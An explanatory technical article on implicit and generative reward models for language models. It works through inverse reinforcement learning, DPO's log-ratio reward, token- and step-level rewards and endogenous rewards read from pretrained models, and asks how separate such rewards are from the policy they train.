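# Implicit and generative reward models: is a reward taken from a language model separate from its policy?

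## Rewards, policies and the claim that rewards transfer better

Implicit and generative reward models use a language model to score answers, so that the scores can be used to train a language model. An implicit reward model computes its score from the probabilities that a model assigns to an answer, while a generative reward model writes out a verdict. Both are used in reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error at collecting a numerical reward. Reinforcement learning has usually kept the reward, which describes the task, separate from the policy, which is the program that carries it out. With these newer rewards, both come from the same kind of model, and sometimes from the same model, so it is unclear how separate they still are.

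### Policy, dynamics and reward

A courier cycles from a bakery to a café every morning to deliver bread. At each junction she can turn left, turn right or ride on. Her *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. If she always does the same thing at a given junction, that action has probability one. The *dynamics* are the rule by which actions change the situation. For example, turning left at the church puts her on Mill Street. A *reward function* scores actions or outcomes by how well they serve the task. Here it might subtract one point for every minute until the bread arrives. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that collects as much total reward as possible under the given dynamics.

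In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell started from an expert's behavior and worked back to a reward which that behavior maximizes. They wanted the reward even though they already had the behavior because they considered a task's reward function, rather than its policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Jordan Alexander quotes this passage in *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction to the field in The Gradient. Abbeel and Ng repeated the claim in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) and described it as a presupposition on which all of reinforcement learning rests.

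In one of Abbeel and Ng's test problems, the reward is much more succinct than the policy. The problem is a grid of 128 by 128 cells, and a policy has to give an action for each of the 16,384 cells. The reward needs only 64 numbers, one for each block of 16 by 16 cells, and about nine in ten of those are zero.

"Robust" refers to situations that the expert never met. The simplest way to copy an expert is behavior cloning, which trains a model to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. Small prediction errors then lead the copy into situations that the recordings don't cover, where it predicts worse and drifts further. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to drive across a city from an expert's routes. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular intersection but learn nothing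 useful about intersections the expert never passed, whereas a learned preference for roads with high speed limits and few stop signs applies at all of them.

The argument that rewards are "transferable" matters most here. Suppose the town closes the bridge on the courier's route. A replacement rider who copies her turns ends up at the barrier. The reward, one point off per minute, still describes the job as well as it did before, and anyone with the new map can optimize it again to find another route. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general argument, which they credit to Russell. Even a slight change to the environment, such as more noise in the outcomes of actions, will probably make a learned policy unusable, because there is no straightforward way to revise it. The reward remains usable and at most needs extending to new situations. Gammelli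 and colleagues make a similar point about changing the agent, since the best policy for the expert may not be the best for an agent with different capabilities.

A copied policy can run in a new environment at once, but a reward has to be optimized again there, which requires working out how that environment behaves. If the reward is itself an estimate, its errors carry over. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the error in the new environment into these two parts, one from imperfect knowledge of the new dynamics and one from the reward estimated in the old environment.

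### Learned rewards do not always win

The argument about the bridge assumes that the rider has the true reward, but a learned reward can be something else. Suppose a reward function gives one point whenever a rider turns as the old courier would have turned. The courier's behavior maximizes this reward, but the reward only restates her policy, so it is no more useful than that policy once the bridge closes. Many rewards fit any one pattern of behavior, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that for a wide class of methods no guarantee of transfer to new dynamics is possible.

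Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this matters in small random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method learned from 100 expert demonstrations and was tested in 1,000 environments with unseen dynamics. The researchers recorded the worst shortfall in value against the best possible policy, in hundredths. When all demonstrations came from a single environment, the cloned policy did better, with a worst shortfall of 15.05, compared with 18.18 for policies optimized for the learned reward in each new environment.

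The order reversed when the learner observed the expert in several environments. A method that chose which of ten environments to observe next reduced the shortfall to 2.86, and cycling through the ten gave 3.15. RIME, an imitation method that learns one policy from demonstrations under varied dynamics and deploys it everywhere, had a shortfall of 4.91. Most of the gain over plain cloning was therefore also available to a policy given more varied demonstrations, and the reward's additional advantage was the smaller drop from 4.91 to about 3. Results were less consistent in a more uneven family of environments. The reward learned from chosen environments still did much better than cloning (12.63 against 20.01), but the reward learned by cycling through the environments did only slightly better than cloning (19.59).

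When all the training environments revealed the same information about the reward, every method did about equally well on them. A reward has little advantage over a policy if nothing relevant changes. This may matter for language models, whose dynamics are unusual.

### The standard pipeline for language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe this in reinforcement learning terms. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the language model is the policy. Given "The color of the sky", it picks "is" and then "blue". The dynamics add each token to the end of the text. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so one can also treat the response as a single action.

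These dynamics are fully known and never change. However, the range of prompts can change, as can the model in training or, where a model uses tools, the part of the world the tools interact with. When people say that a reward for language models transfers, they usually mean that it transfers across one of these changes, which the classical argument about altered dynamics does not automatically cover.

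The missing piece is the reward. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that researchers turned to human preferences for just such domains, where designing a reward function is hard. In the standard pipeline a developer samples two responses to the same prompt and asks a person which is better. Many thousands of these pairs then serve to fit a reward, through a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ as

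$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If the two responses have rewards of 2 and 1, people should choose the better one about 73% of the time. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same 73%. Only differences count, so the comparisons leave open any amount that depends on the prompt alone.

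The function $r$ is usually an *explicit reward model*, a language model with an added output layer that gives a response one numerical score. Training adjusts its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the response the person chose and $y_l$ is the other.

Then comes reinforcement learning proper. The policy $\pi$ generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the policy towards higher scores, subject to a restraint:

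$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference model*, usually the model from which training started, and $\beta$ is a number the developer picks. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the *log-ratio* $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. If the reference model gave a response a probability of 10% and the policy now gives it 40%, the log-ratio is log 4, or about 1.39. With $\beta = 0.1$, that response needs roughly 0.14 of extra reward to offset the *KL penalty*. The penalty is there because the reward model was trained on a limited set of responses. Its scores mean little for text far from that set, and an unrestrained policy would sooner or later produce strange text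 that happens to score well.

In this pipeline, the reward model and the policy are separate sets of weights, though both may start from the same pretrained model. A developer can freeze one while training the other, or keep the reward model and replace the policy.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method from 2023, removes the need for a second set of weights. It fits the policy directly to the preference pairs, rearranging the objective above so that $\beta$ times the policy's log-ratio serves as the reward. This reward is called the *implicit reward model*. It blurs the division between reward and policy because every update to the policy also updates the reward.

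A *generative reward model* reads a prompt and a response and generates a verdict, such as a grade or the word "correct", with or without written reasoning. It can have its own weights, but it generates the verdict token by token, just as a policy generates a response. A developer may well use the same model to answer the questions and grade the answers.

### Three tests of a separate reward

Whether a reward of either kind is still a separate description of the task depends on what "separate" means. The word has at least three meanings here, and a reward can be separate in one sense but not in another.

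By the *information* test, a reward is separate from its policy if it contains information that the policy does not. An explicit reward model passes when it has learned from human comparisons that the policy was not trained on. An implicit reward is calculated from the policy and the reference model, so anyone with both models already has the reward. It therefore seems not to be separate in this sense, though this doesn't settle whether it is separate in other senses.

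A reward could contain nothing new and still be more useful than the policy for transferring the task. The *reuse* test is whether optimizing the reward again, with another model or in another environment, works better than copying the policy. The comparison with copying is essential because a reward can look transferable without it, as Villin and colleagues' single-environment reward would have. For a language model, copying means training the new model on the old one's answers or token probabilities.

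*Independence* concerns whether a reward model's mistakes stay fixed while the policy trains. If a reward model that overrates long answers has frozen weights, the fault stays the same size, and a developer can measure it beforehand and correct for it. If the scores come from the policy's current weights, the fault can grow during training, because with an implicit reward any update that makes a wrong answer more probable also raises that answer's score. Freezing keeps the reward from changing but does not make it accurate, and a frozen copy of the policy starts out with all of the policy's blind spots.

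A reward for the courier's replacement can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the bakery estimates from a year of her routes and a street map that she counts a steep climb as three minutes of riding. The estimate adds no information to her habits and the map, because the bakery computed it from them. It may still pass the reuse test. In the next town, where her habits don't apply to any street, a rider who optimizes it will find quick, flat routes. The list that awards a point for each of her old turns is useless in the next town, but it passes the independence test because it is written on paper and its errors stay the same whatever the new rider learns. If the bakery instead asks the new rider to rate each of his trips, his ratings will include information that his route does not, such as how tired he was, but they will drift as he gets used to the way he rides.

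## How direct preference optimization turns a policy into a reward

DPO derives its reward from the objective of the standard pipeline, which is average reward minus the KL penalty. For any given reward, a short formula gives the one policy that maximizes this objective. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) inverted the formula to find a reward for which a given policy is optimal.

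### The best policy for a given reward

Suppose the prompt is "Can I freeze bread?" and the only possible responses are "No", "Yes, briefly" and "Yes, sliced". The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. A policy that always answers "Yes, sliced" has an expected reward of 2 and a KL penalty of log(1/0.2), about 1.61, which leaves 0.39. A policy identical to the reference model has an expected reward of 0.7 and no penalty. The best policy lies between these two.

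To find it, imagine moving a little probability from one response to another. The move helps if the response that gains probability has a higher value of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ than the response that loses it. At the optimum $\pi^*$ no move helps, so this quantity must be the same for every response to the prompt. Solving for $\pi^*$, and requiring the probabilities to add up to one, gives

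$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results. In the bread example, the products are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which add up to $Z = 2.79$. Dividing by $Z$ gives probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Subtracting this policy's penalty of 0.32 from its average reward of 1.35 leaves 1.03, which equals $\beta \log Z$.

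### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms and rearranging turns the same formula into an expression for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a real language model. But the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels.

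What remains is a prediction of people's choices that uses nothing but the two models' probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues replaced the unknown optimum with a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and fitted it to the recorded choices by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(h_w - h_l)\big], \qquad h_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)} \quad \text{for } i = w, l.$$

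This is the loss for an explicit reward model, with β times the log-ratio in place of $r$. Reinforcement learning is not needed, because the policy whose probabilities define the fitted reward already maximizes that reward under the KL penalty.

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by how badly the current implicit reward ranks the pair. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so all log-ratios are zero and the weight is 0.5. The weight drops to 0.12 if the implicit reward comes to favor the chosen response by two points, and rises to 0.88 if it comes to favor the rejected response by the same amount. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

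### What the log-ratio loses and what it needs

In the bread example, the log-ratios of the best policy can be set beside the rewards that produced it.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| Yes, briefly | 0.30 | 1 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Yes, sliced | 0.20 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

Every log-ratio is the reward minus 1.03, the value of $\beta \log Z(x)$ for this prompt, so the gaps between responses are unchanged. Human comparisons don't depend on that constant. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and they prove that equivalent rewards imply the same choices and the same best policy. They also prove that each family of equivalent rewards includes one that is β times a log-ratio, the one for which $Z(x) = 1$. Writing the reward this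 way therefore doesn't limit which preferences the Bradley-Terry model can learn.

The constant does matter for comparisons between prompts. Take a second prompt whose three responses also have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, but to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Its constant is 0.20, and the log-ratios are −0.20, 0.80 and 1.80. A response with a reward of 1 thus has a log-ratio of −0.03 on the bread prompt and 0.80 on this one. Log-ratios therefore can't show which of two prompts received the better response, although they can rank responses to the same prompt.

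A good response can have a negative log-ratio. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that the average log-ratio over the reference model's own responses is minus a KL divergence, so it must fall below zero once the policy moves away from the reference model. In the bread example it is −0.33. Developers often make the reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses, and in that case the average for chosen responses has to fall too. This explains why the probability of chosen responses can drop during DPO training even as the gap between chosen and rejected responses widens.

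The reference model is indispensable. On the bread prompt, the policy's probabilities alone would still rank the responses correctly, but the gaps between their logarithms would shrink from 1 each to 0.49 and 0.59. On the second prompt, the probabilities alone would reverse the ranking. The best policy gives the worst response a probability of 0.74, the middle one 0.20 and the best one 0.06, because the reference model favored the worst response too strongly for the reward to overcome.

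Losing β matters less, because the reward loses its scale but still ranks responses in the same order. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues note in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that multiplying a reward by a number has the same effect as dividing β by that number. On the bread prompt, rewards of 0, 2 and 4 with β = 1 give the same probabilities as rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with β = 0.5, about 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. Anyone who wants to optimize the reward again needs the scale, because two rewards that rank every pair of responses alike can still produce different policies.

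### Log-ratios of single tokens

So far a whole response has counted as one action, but its log-ratio is also the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) worked out what these smaller numbers mean. Let $s$ be the text so far, $a$ the next token and $s'$ the text with that token added. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most that any policy can still expect to collect from $s$ onwards, after KL penalties. For the best policy,

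$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s).$$

The right-hand side is the token's *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that situation, counting later consequences (here net of the KL penalty).

In the bread example, suppose that "Yes", "briefly" and "sliced" are single tokens and that the reward arrives only at the end. $V^*$ is 1.03 before the response begins and rises to 1.52 after "Yes", because the worst answer is no longer possible. "Yes" therefore scores about 0.50, even though no reward has arrived yet. "Sliced" then scores 0.48. "Briefly" scores −0.52 although it leads to a reward of 1, because "sliced" would have led to a reward of 2. Up to rounding, the token scores add up to the log-ratios in the table.

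A token's log-ratio thus combines reward with forecasts of future reward, $V^*$. Over a complete response, every $V^*$ except the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting value remains, which is constant for a given prompt. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding such differences between successive values to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Their result assumes fixed dynamics, but if the dynamics change, advantages can be misleading as rewards because their forecasts were made for the old dynamics.

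To see whether training produces sensible token scores, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job from entry-level to management. The log-ratios changed at the false salary and job level but barely changed elsewhere, even though the training data compared only whole summaries. The result is promising, but it rests on a few examples that the researchers inspected by eye.

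The researchers also searched for the summaries to which the trained policy gave the highest probability, which in theory is equivalent to searching for the highest KL-penalized reward. Keeping five candidate summaries at each token raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%. With more candidates, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell again. They take this as a sign of overoptimization, which is expected when searching hard against an imperfect learned reward.

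### Rewards for steps of reasoning

If log-ratios spread a verdict on a whole answer over its tokens, they could also grade the steps of a mathematical solution. A model that does this is a *process reward model*, and training one normally requires a label for every step. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) describes a way to do without the labels. The method takes sampled solutions that carry a single mark, right or wrong, for the final answer. It adds up β times the log-ratios of all tokens, passes the sum $R$ through σ to obtain a predicted probability of success, and minimizes

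$$-\big[\,o \log \sigma(R) + (1-o)\log(1-\sigma(R))\,\big],$$

where $o$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score of a step is then the part of the sum that comes from its tokens. On the MATH benchmark these implicit process rewards did better than the baselines and cost less to develop. Additional training on step labels brought no further improvement.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in this approach. Training constrains only the total reward for a response, but users of a process reward model rely on the rewards for its parts. Suppose the data contain "Yes, briefly" but neither of the other two answers. A total of −0.03 is compatible with 0.50 for "Yes" and −0.52 for "briefly", or with 0 and −0.03. Data on every possible response would determine the split, because the probabilities of whole responses determine those of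 their tokens. Real datasets contain only a few samples per prompt, so the split may reflect formatting or other habits that happen to accompany right answers.

Their remedy is to train the partial sums as well. After each token $t$, they average the log-ratios up to that point,

$$\bar{v}_t = \frac{\beta}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid s_i)},$$

and train every $\bar{v}_t$ to predict whether the solution will end in a right answer. The score of a step is the change in the running sum of log-ratios from its beginning to its end. Gao and colleagues tested this with the small model Qwen3-0.6B on ProcessBench, a benchmark for locating errors in worked solutions. The F1 score, out of 100, rose to 39.1, compared with 25.4 for the earlier implicit process rewards and 27.8 for a DPO reward. When the task was to pick the best of several complete solutions,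 accuracy rose only from 26.3 and 25.1 to 28.1. The older rewards had evidently learned much more about whole solutions than about which step went wrong.

The same difficulty arises in models that take images as input. In *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) accept that DPO fits an advantage, but observe that a preference between whole responses does not directly show which tokens deserve credit. They therefore give more weight to tokens that the model seems to guess rather than base on the image.

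Better step scores still depend on the policy as well as the task. Gao and colleagues define the target score for a partial solution as the chance that a particular policy will complete it correctly. A stronger policy may correctly finish a solution that a weaker one would get wrong, so the right score for the same text changes as the policy improves. They therefore keep updating the reward model with new solutions during reinforcement learning.

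### Why the identity cannot show that the reward is the intended one

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the inversion assumes nothing about $r$ and so holds for every reward, including the true one. The algebra therefore does not rule out a wrong reward.

Any policy can be assigned a reward equal to β times its log-ratio. Multiplying the reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ then returns the policy itself, with $Z = 1$, so the policy is optimal for this reward. Even a bad policy is optimal for its own reward, because that reward only restates the policy. On the bread prompt, a bad policy might give "No" a probability of 0.80 and the other answers 0.15 and 0.05. Its log-ratios are 0.47, −0.69 and −1.39, and it is optimal for the reward they define.

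Any claim that a log-ratio describes what people want therefore depends on the comparisons used to train the policy. The comparisons have to be numerous and varied enough, the Bradley-Terry model has to describe people's choices reasonably well, and the trained policy has to fit the comparisons. An explicit reward model depends on the same conditions. Even when they hold, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, many rewards can explain the same comparisons, and it can be impossible to tell a spurious feature, such as length, from a relevant one. Testing the log-ratio on comparisons it was not trained on provides some evidence about this, which the identity alone cannot provide.

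### The conditional-equivalence objection

A more direct challenge came from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, where RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard pipeline. Their argument concerns the gap $\delta_\pi = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$, which is positive if a policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Let $\Delta r$ be the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. For the best policy, the formula for the optimum then implies

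$$\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \Delta r / \beta.$$

If the reference model favors the rejected response strongly enough, the best policy will still favor it. This happened on the second prompt above, where the worst response kept a probability of 0.74. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective only if the data contains no such pairs. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference model and β = 0.1, they found that 45.5% of the pairs in a standard preference dataset were of this kind.

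The rate near one half is less alarming than it looks. In their data, the reward term in the formula averaged 0.20, while the reference model's gap had a standard deviation of 46.69, so that gap determines the sign of the result in almost every pair. A response's probability is a product over its tokens, so long responses tend to have low probabilities however good they are. If length and wording mostly determine which response is more probable, one would expect a rate of roughly one half.

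The identity holds even where the condition fails. On the second prompt, the log-ratios were −0.20, 0.80 and 1.80, which rank the responses correctly and preserve the gaps between their rewards. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the substitution behind DPO is valid regardless of the sign of $\delta_{\pi^*}$, and that the RLHF optimum prefers the rejected response in these cases too. But they dispute that minimizing the DPO loss leads to that optimum.

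Their proof starts at the RLHF optimum and shifts some more probability from the rejected to the chosen response in a pair that violates the condition. This lowers the DPO loss, so the RLHF optimum cannot be the DPO optimum. But the same shift also lowers the loss for a pair that meets the condition if that pair is labeled in only one direction, because $-\log \sigma$ keeps falling as the gap widens. The proof therefore depends on one-way labels and not on the reference model's preferences.

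Under the Bradley-Terry model, rewards of 2 and 0 mean that about 88% of people choose the better response. With labels in this proportion, the loss is lowest when σ of the implicit reward gap equals the same proportion, which happens at a gap of exactly 2. This holds for any reference model that gives both responses some probability. The objection does not affect the identity or the solution for unlimited data.

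It does point to a real problem with finite data, where most pairs have a single label and nothing in the loss stops the gap from growing. An explicit reward model is trained with the same loss and has the same tendency. In the standard pipeline, though, the policy is then trained in a separate stage with a KL penalty, whereas in DPO inflating the reward directly changes the policy. Yang and colleagues cite work by Fisch and colleagues in which DPO's implicit rewards drifted towards infinity and the resulting policies often gave even preferred responses a probability near zero.

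Training can also slow down too early. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability 40 lower than the rejected one, and β is 0.1. By the time the policy gives the two responses equal probability, the chosen one's implicit reward is already 4 points higher, and the weight on the pair has shrunk from 0.5 to about 0.02. The policy may therefore keep giving the rejected response a higher probability even though its implicit reward ranks the pair correctly.

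Yang and colleagues produced such conditions on purpose by first fine-tuning the reference model on rejected responses from 20, 30 or 40% of the data. They compared DPO with their own method, CPO, which requires a larger gap for pairs to which the reference model gives low probabilities. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers, length-corrected win rates were between 15 and 17% for DPO and between 24 and 28% for CPO. DPO evidently recovers badly from a poor reference model. The experiment does not show that reinforcement learning with an explicit reward would have recovered better, and by the formula above, the reference model's bias would carry over to the optimum of that method too.

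Reinforcement learning does not always reach the shared optimum either. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose, by training a small model to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO obtained more reward at a given KL divergence, even when PPO could use the true reward directly. Both methods aim at the same best policy, so PPO must not have reached it.

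### Does the log-ratio hold information that the policy lacks?

The log-ratio fails the information test if the developer has the reference model and β as well as the policy, but the policy alone is not enough. For example, policy probabilities of 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06 imply rewards that rise in steps of one if the reference model's probabilities were 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, but they imply no preference if the reference model's probabilities were the same as the policy's. Everything that people's comparisons added to the reward is in the difference between the policy and the reference model.

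Because the inversion holds for any reward, we could also recover an explicit reward model's scores, up to a constant for each prompt, from a policy that had fully optimized it. In practice the policy never reaches this optimum. An explicit reward model trained on comparisons adds information about the ranking of responses only where the policy falls short, for example on prompts that the policy's training did not cover.

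## Reading a reward out of a pretrained model

DPO needs human comparisons and a reference model to read a reward out of a policy. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argued that neither is necessary, because any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a usable reward. They call it the *endogenous reward* and compute it from the model's *logits*, the raw scores the model gives every possible next token before converting them into probabilities.

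### From next-token prediction to a reward

The argument treats whoever wrote the training text as an expert and looks for a reward that explains the expert's choices. Li and colleagues assume that the expert maximizes total reward plus a bonus for *entropy*, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. The bonus has a weight α. As before, $s$ is the text so far, $a$ the next token and $s'$ the text with that token added. The token's Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, is the reward it brings plus the most that the expert can still expect to collect afterwards, bonus included. Such an expert picks tokens with probability

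$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\alpha}}.$$

The expert's Q-values are unknown, but we can search for the values that make the recorded text most probable. Inverse soft Q-learning, an existing method of inverse reinforcement learning, does this offline, from a fixed dataset. Next-token training is the same search, because a language model converts logits into probabilities by the same formula that converts Q-values into the expert's probabilities, and training makes the recorded text as probable as possible. The logits of a trained model can therefore serve as Q-values.

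To get the reward for a single token, subtract what the expert can still expect after it. With $V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$, this step (the inverse soft Bellman operator) gives

$$\hat r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s') = \alpha \log \hat\pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s').$$

As with DPO's token scores, every $V$ except the first cancels in the sum over a whole response, leaving a total reward of $\alpha \log \hat\pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$. Since $V(x)$ is the same for every response to a given prompt, more probable responses to that prompt get higher rewards.

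The endogenous reward is close to the DPO reward. An entropy bonus has the same effect as a KL penalty for diverging from a uniform model, which gives every token equal probability, so the endogenous reward amounts to a log-ratio with the uniform model as the reference. This reward clearly fails the information test, because the policy's probabilities are enough to compute the ranking.

On the bread prompt, the reference model gave "No", "Yes, briefly" and "Yes, sliced" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With α = 1, their log-probabilities are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. The human rewards were 0, 1 and 2, so the endogenous reward ranks the responses in reverse order. It can rank them correctly only if better responses are also more common. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists two assumptions behind the derivation, deterministic dynamics and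 near-optimal demonstrations. Text generation has deterministic dynamics, but near-optimality is hard to accept for pretraining data, much of which is not expert behavior. It is more plausible for fine-tuning on selected demonstrations, for which *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives a similar equivalence.

The rewards of single tokens are less well defined than the total reward of a response. Adding the same number to every logit after a given prefix changes no probability, so next-token training does not determine that number. It cancels when the token rewards are summed over a whole response, apart from a constant that depends only on the prompt, but it changes how the total is divided among the tokens.

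### Ranking responses

The first theorem in *Generalist Reward Models* concerns comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. Let ε be the largest difference between the expert's and the model's log-probabilities, taken over every situation and every token. If both responses have $H$ tokens, the preference probability computed from the endogenous reward differs from the true one by at most

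$$\frac{\alpha H}{2}\,\varepsilon.$$

In the proof, each response's reward is off by at most $\alpha H \varepsilon$, apart from a constant that depends only on the prompt. That constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the gap between their rewards is off by at most $2\alpha H \varepsilon$. The slope of σ is at most 1/4, so applying σ to the gap reduces the error by at least a factor of four.

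The bound is weak for texts of ordinary length. With α = 1 and ε = 0.01, it allows an error of 0.5 at 100 tokens, and at 200 tokens it allows an error of 1, which rules out nothing. An ε of 0.01 is also hard to achieve, since the maximum includes situations that never appear in the training data. If the expert gives a token a probability of one in a million and the model gives it one in ten thousand, ε is at least 4.6, even though the token almost never appears.

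Experiments are therefore a better guide. Li and colleagues measured how often the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, was higher for the better of two responses on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. They compared it with explicit reward models and with a prompted verifier, which scores a response by the probability that the same Qwen model outputs "yes" when prompted to judge whether the response is good. These are some of their results, in percent.

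| Reward | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Hard subset | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B (explicit) | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (explicit) | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Prompted verifier | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |

The endogenous reward matched the best explicit reward model on the list without any training on preferences, but only because it scored well on chat. It was only a little better than guessing in math and code, and no better than guessing on the hard subset, where the prompted verifier reached 57.8%. Since both scores came from the same weights, the model must have contained information about quality that the probability of a response did not reflect. Li and colleagues point out that the verifier is formally a special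 case of their reward, with "Yes" as the response, but the probability of writing an answer is still different from the probability of approving it.

The reward in the experiments also differs from the one in the theorems. On RM-Bench, each token counted 0.93 times as much as the one before, down to a floor of 0.03, which the weights reach at about the 50th token. The other experiments used a factor of 0.95 and no floor, so the 100th token had 0.6% of the first token's weight. With unequal weights, the $V$ terms no longer cancel, and the score depends partly on numbers that training does not determine. A lead of 0.1 points over Skywork-Reward could easily come from the choice of weights.

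A system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, changes the reward considerably. Li and colleagues used a dataset with different preferences for each of four fields. With the prompt for academic users, the endogenous reward chose correctly on 76.9% of academic pairs and 52.6% of entertainment pairs. With the entertainment prompt, the figures were 30.4% and 72.1%. They conclude that the reward can be steered with instructions, unlike an explicit reward model, whose preferences are fixed. But the prompt changes what the model would write in the same way, so this flexibility is as much a property of the policy as of the reward.

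### What training on the reward does

The second theorem bounds the true reward lost, relative to the expert, by the original model and by a policy that maximizes the endogenous reward. The bound is proportional to $H^2\varepsilon$ for the original model and to $H\varepsilon$ for the new policy, where $H$ is the response length. The quadratic growth reflects how mistakes compound in behavior cloning. The new policy's loss comes only from errors in the reward, which add up token by token.

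Both results are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the original model does worse in any particular case. The assumption about ε matters even more here, because cloning fails in situations the expert's data doesn't cover, and the theorem assumes the model's log-probabilities, and hence its rewards, are nearly right in those situations too.

The policy in the theorem maximizes the reward without an entropy bonus, so it always gives the most probable response. If we add the bonus with weight $w$ and use the model's own log-probability as the reward, the best policy is proportional to $\hat\pi(y \mid x)^{1/w}$. On the bread prompt, this gives the following probabilities.

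| Entropy weight | No | Yes, briefly | Yes, sliced |
|---|---|---|---|
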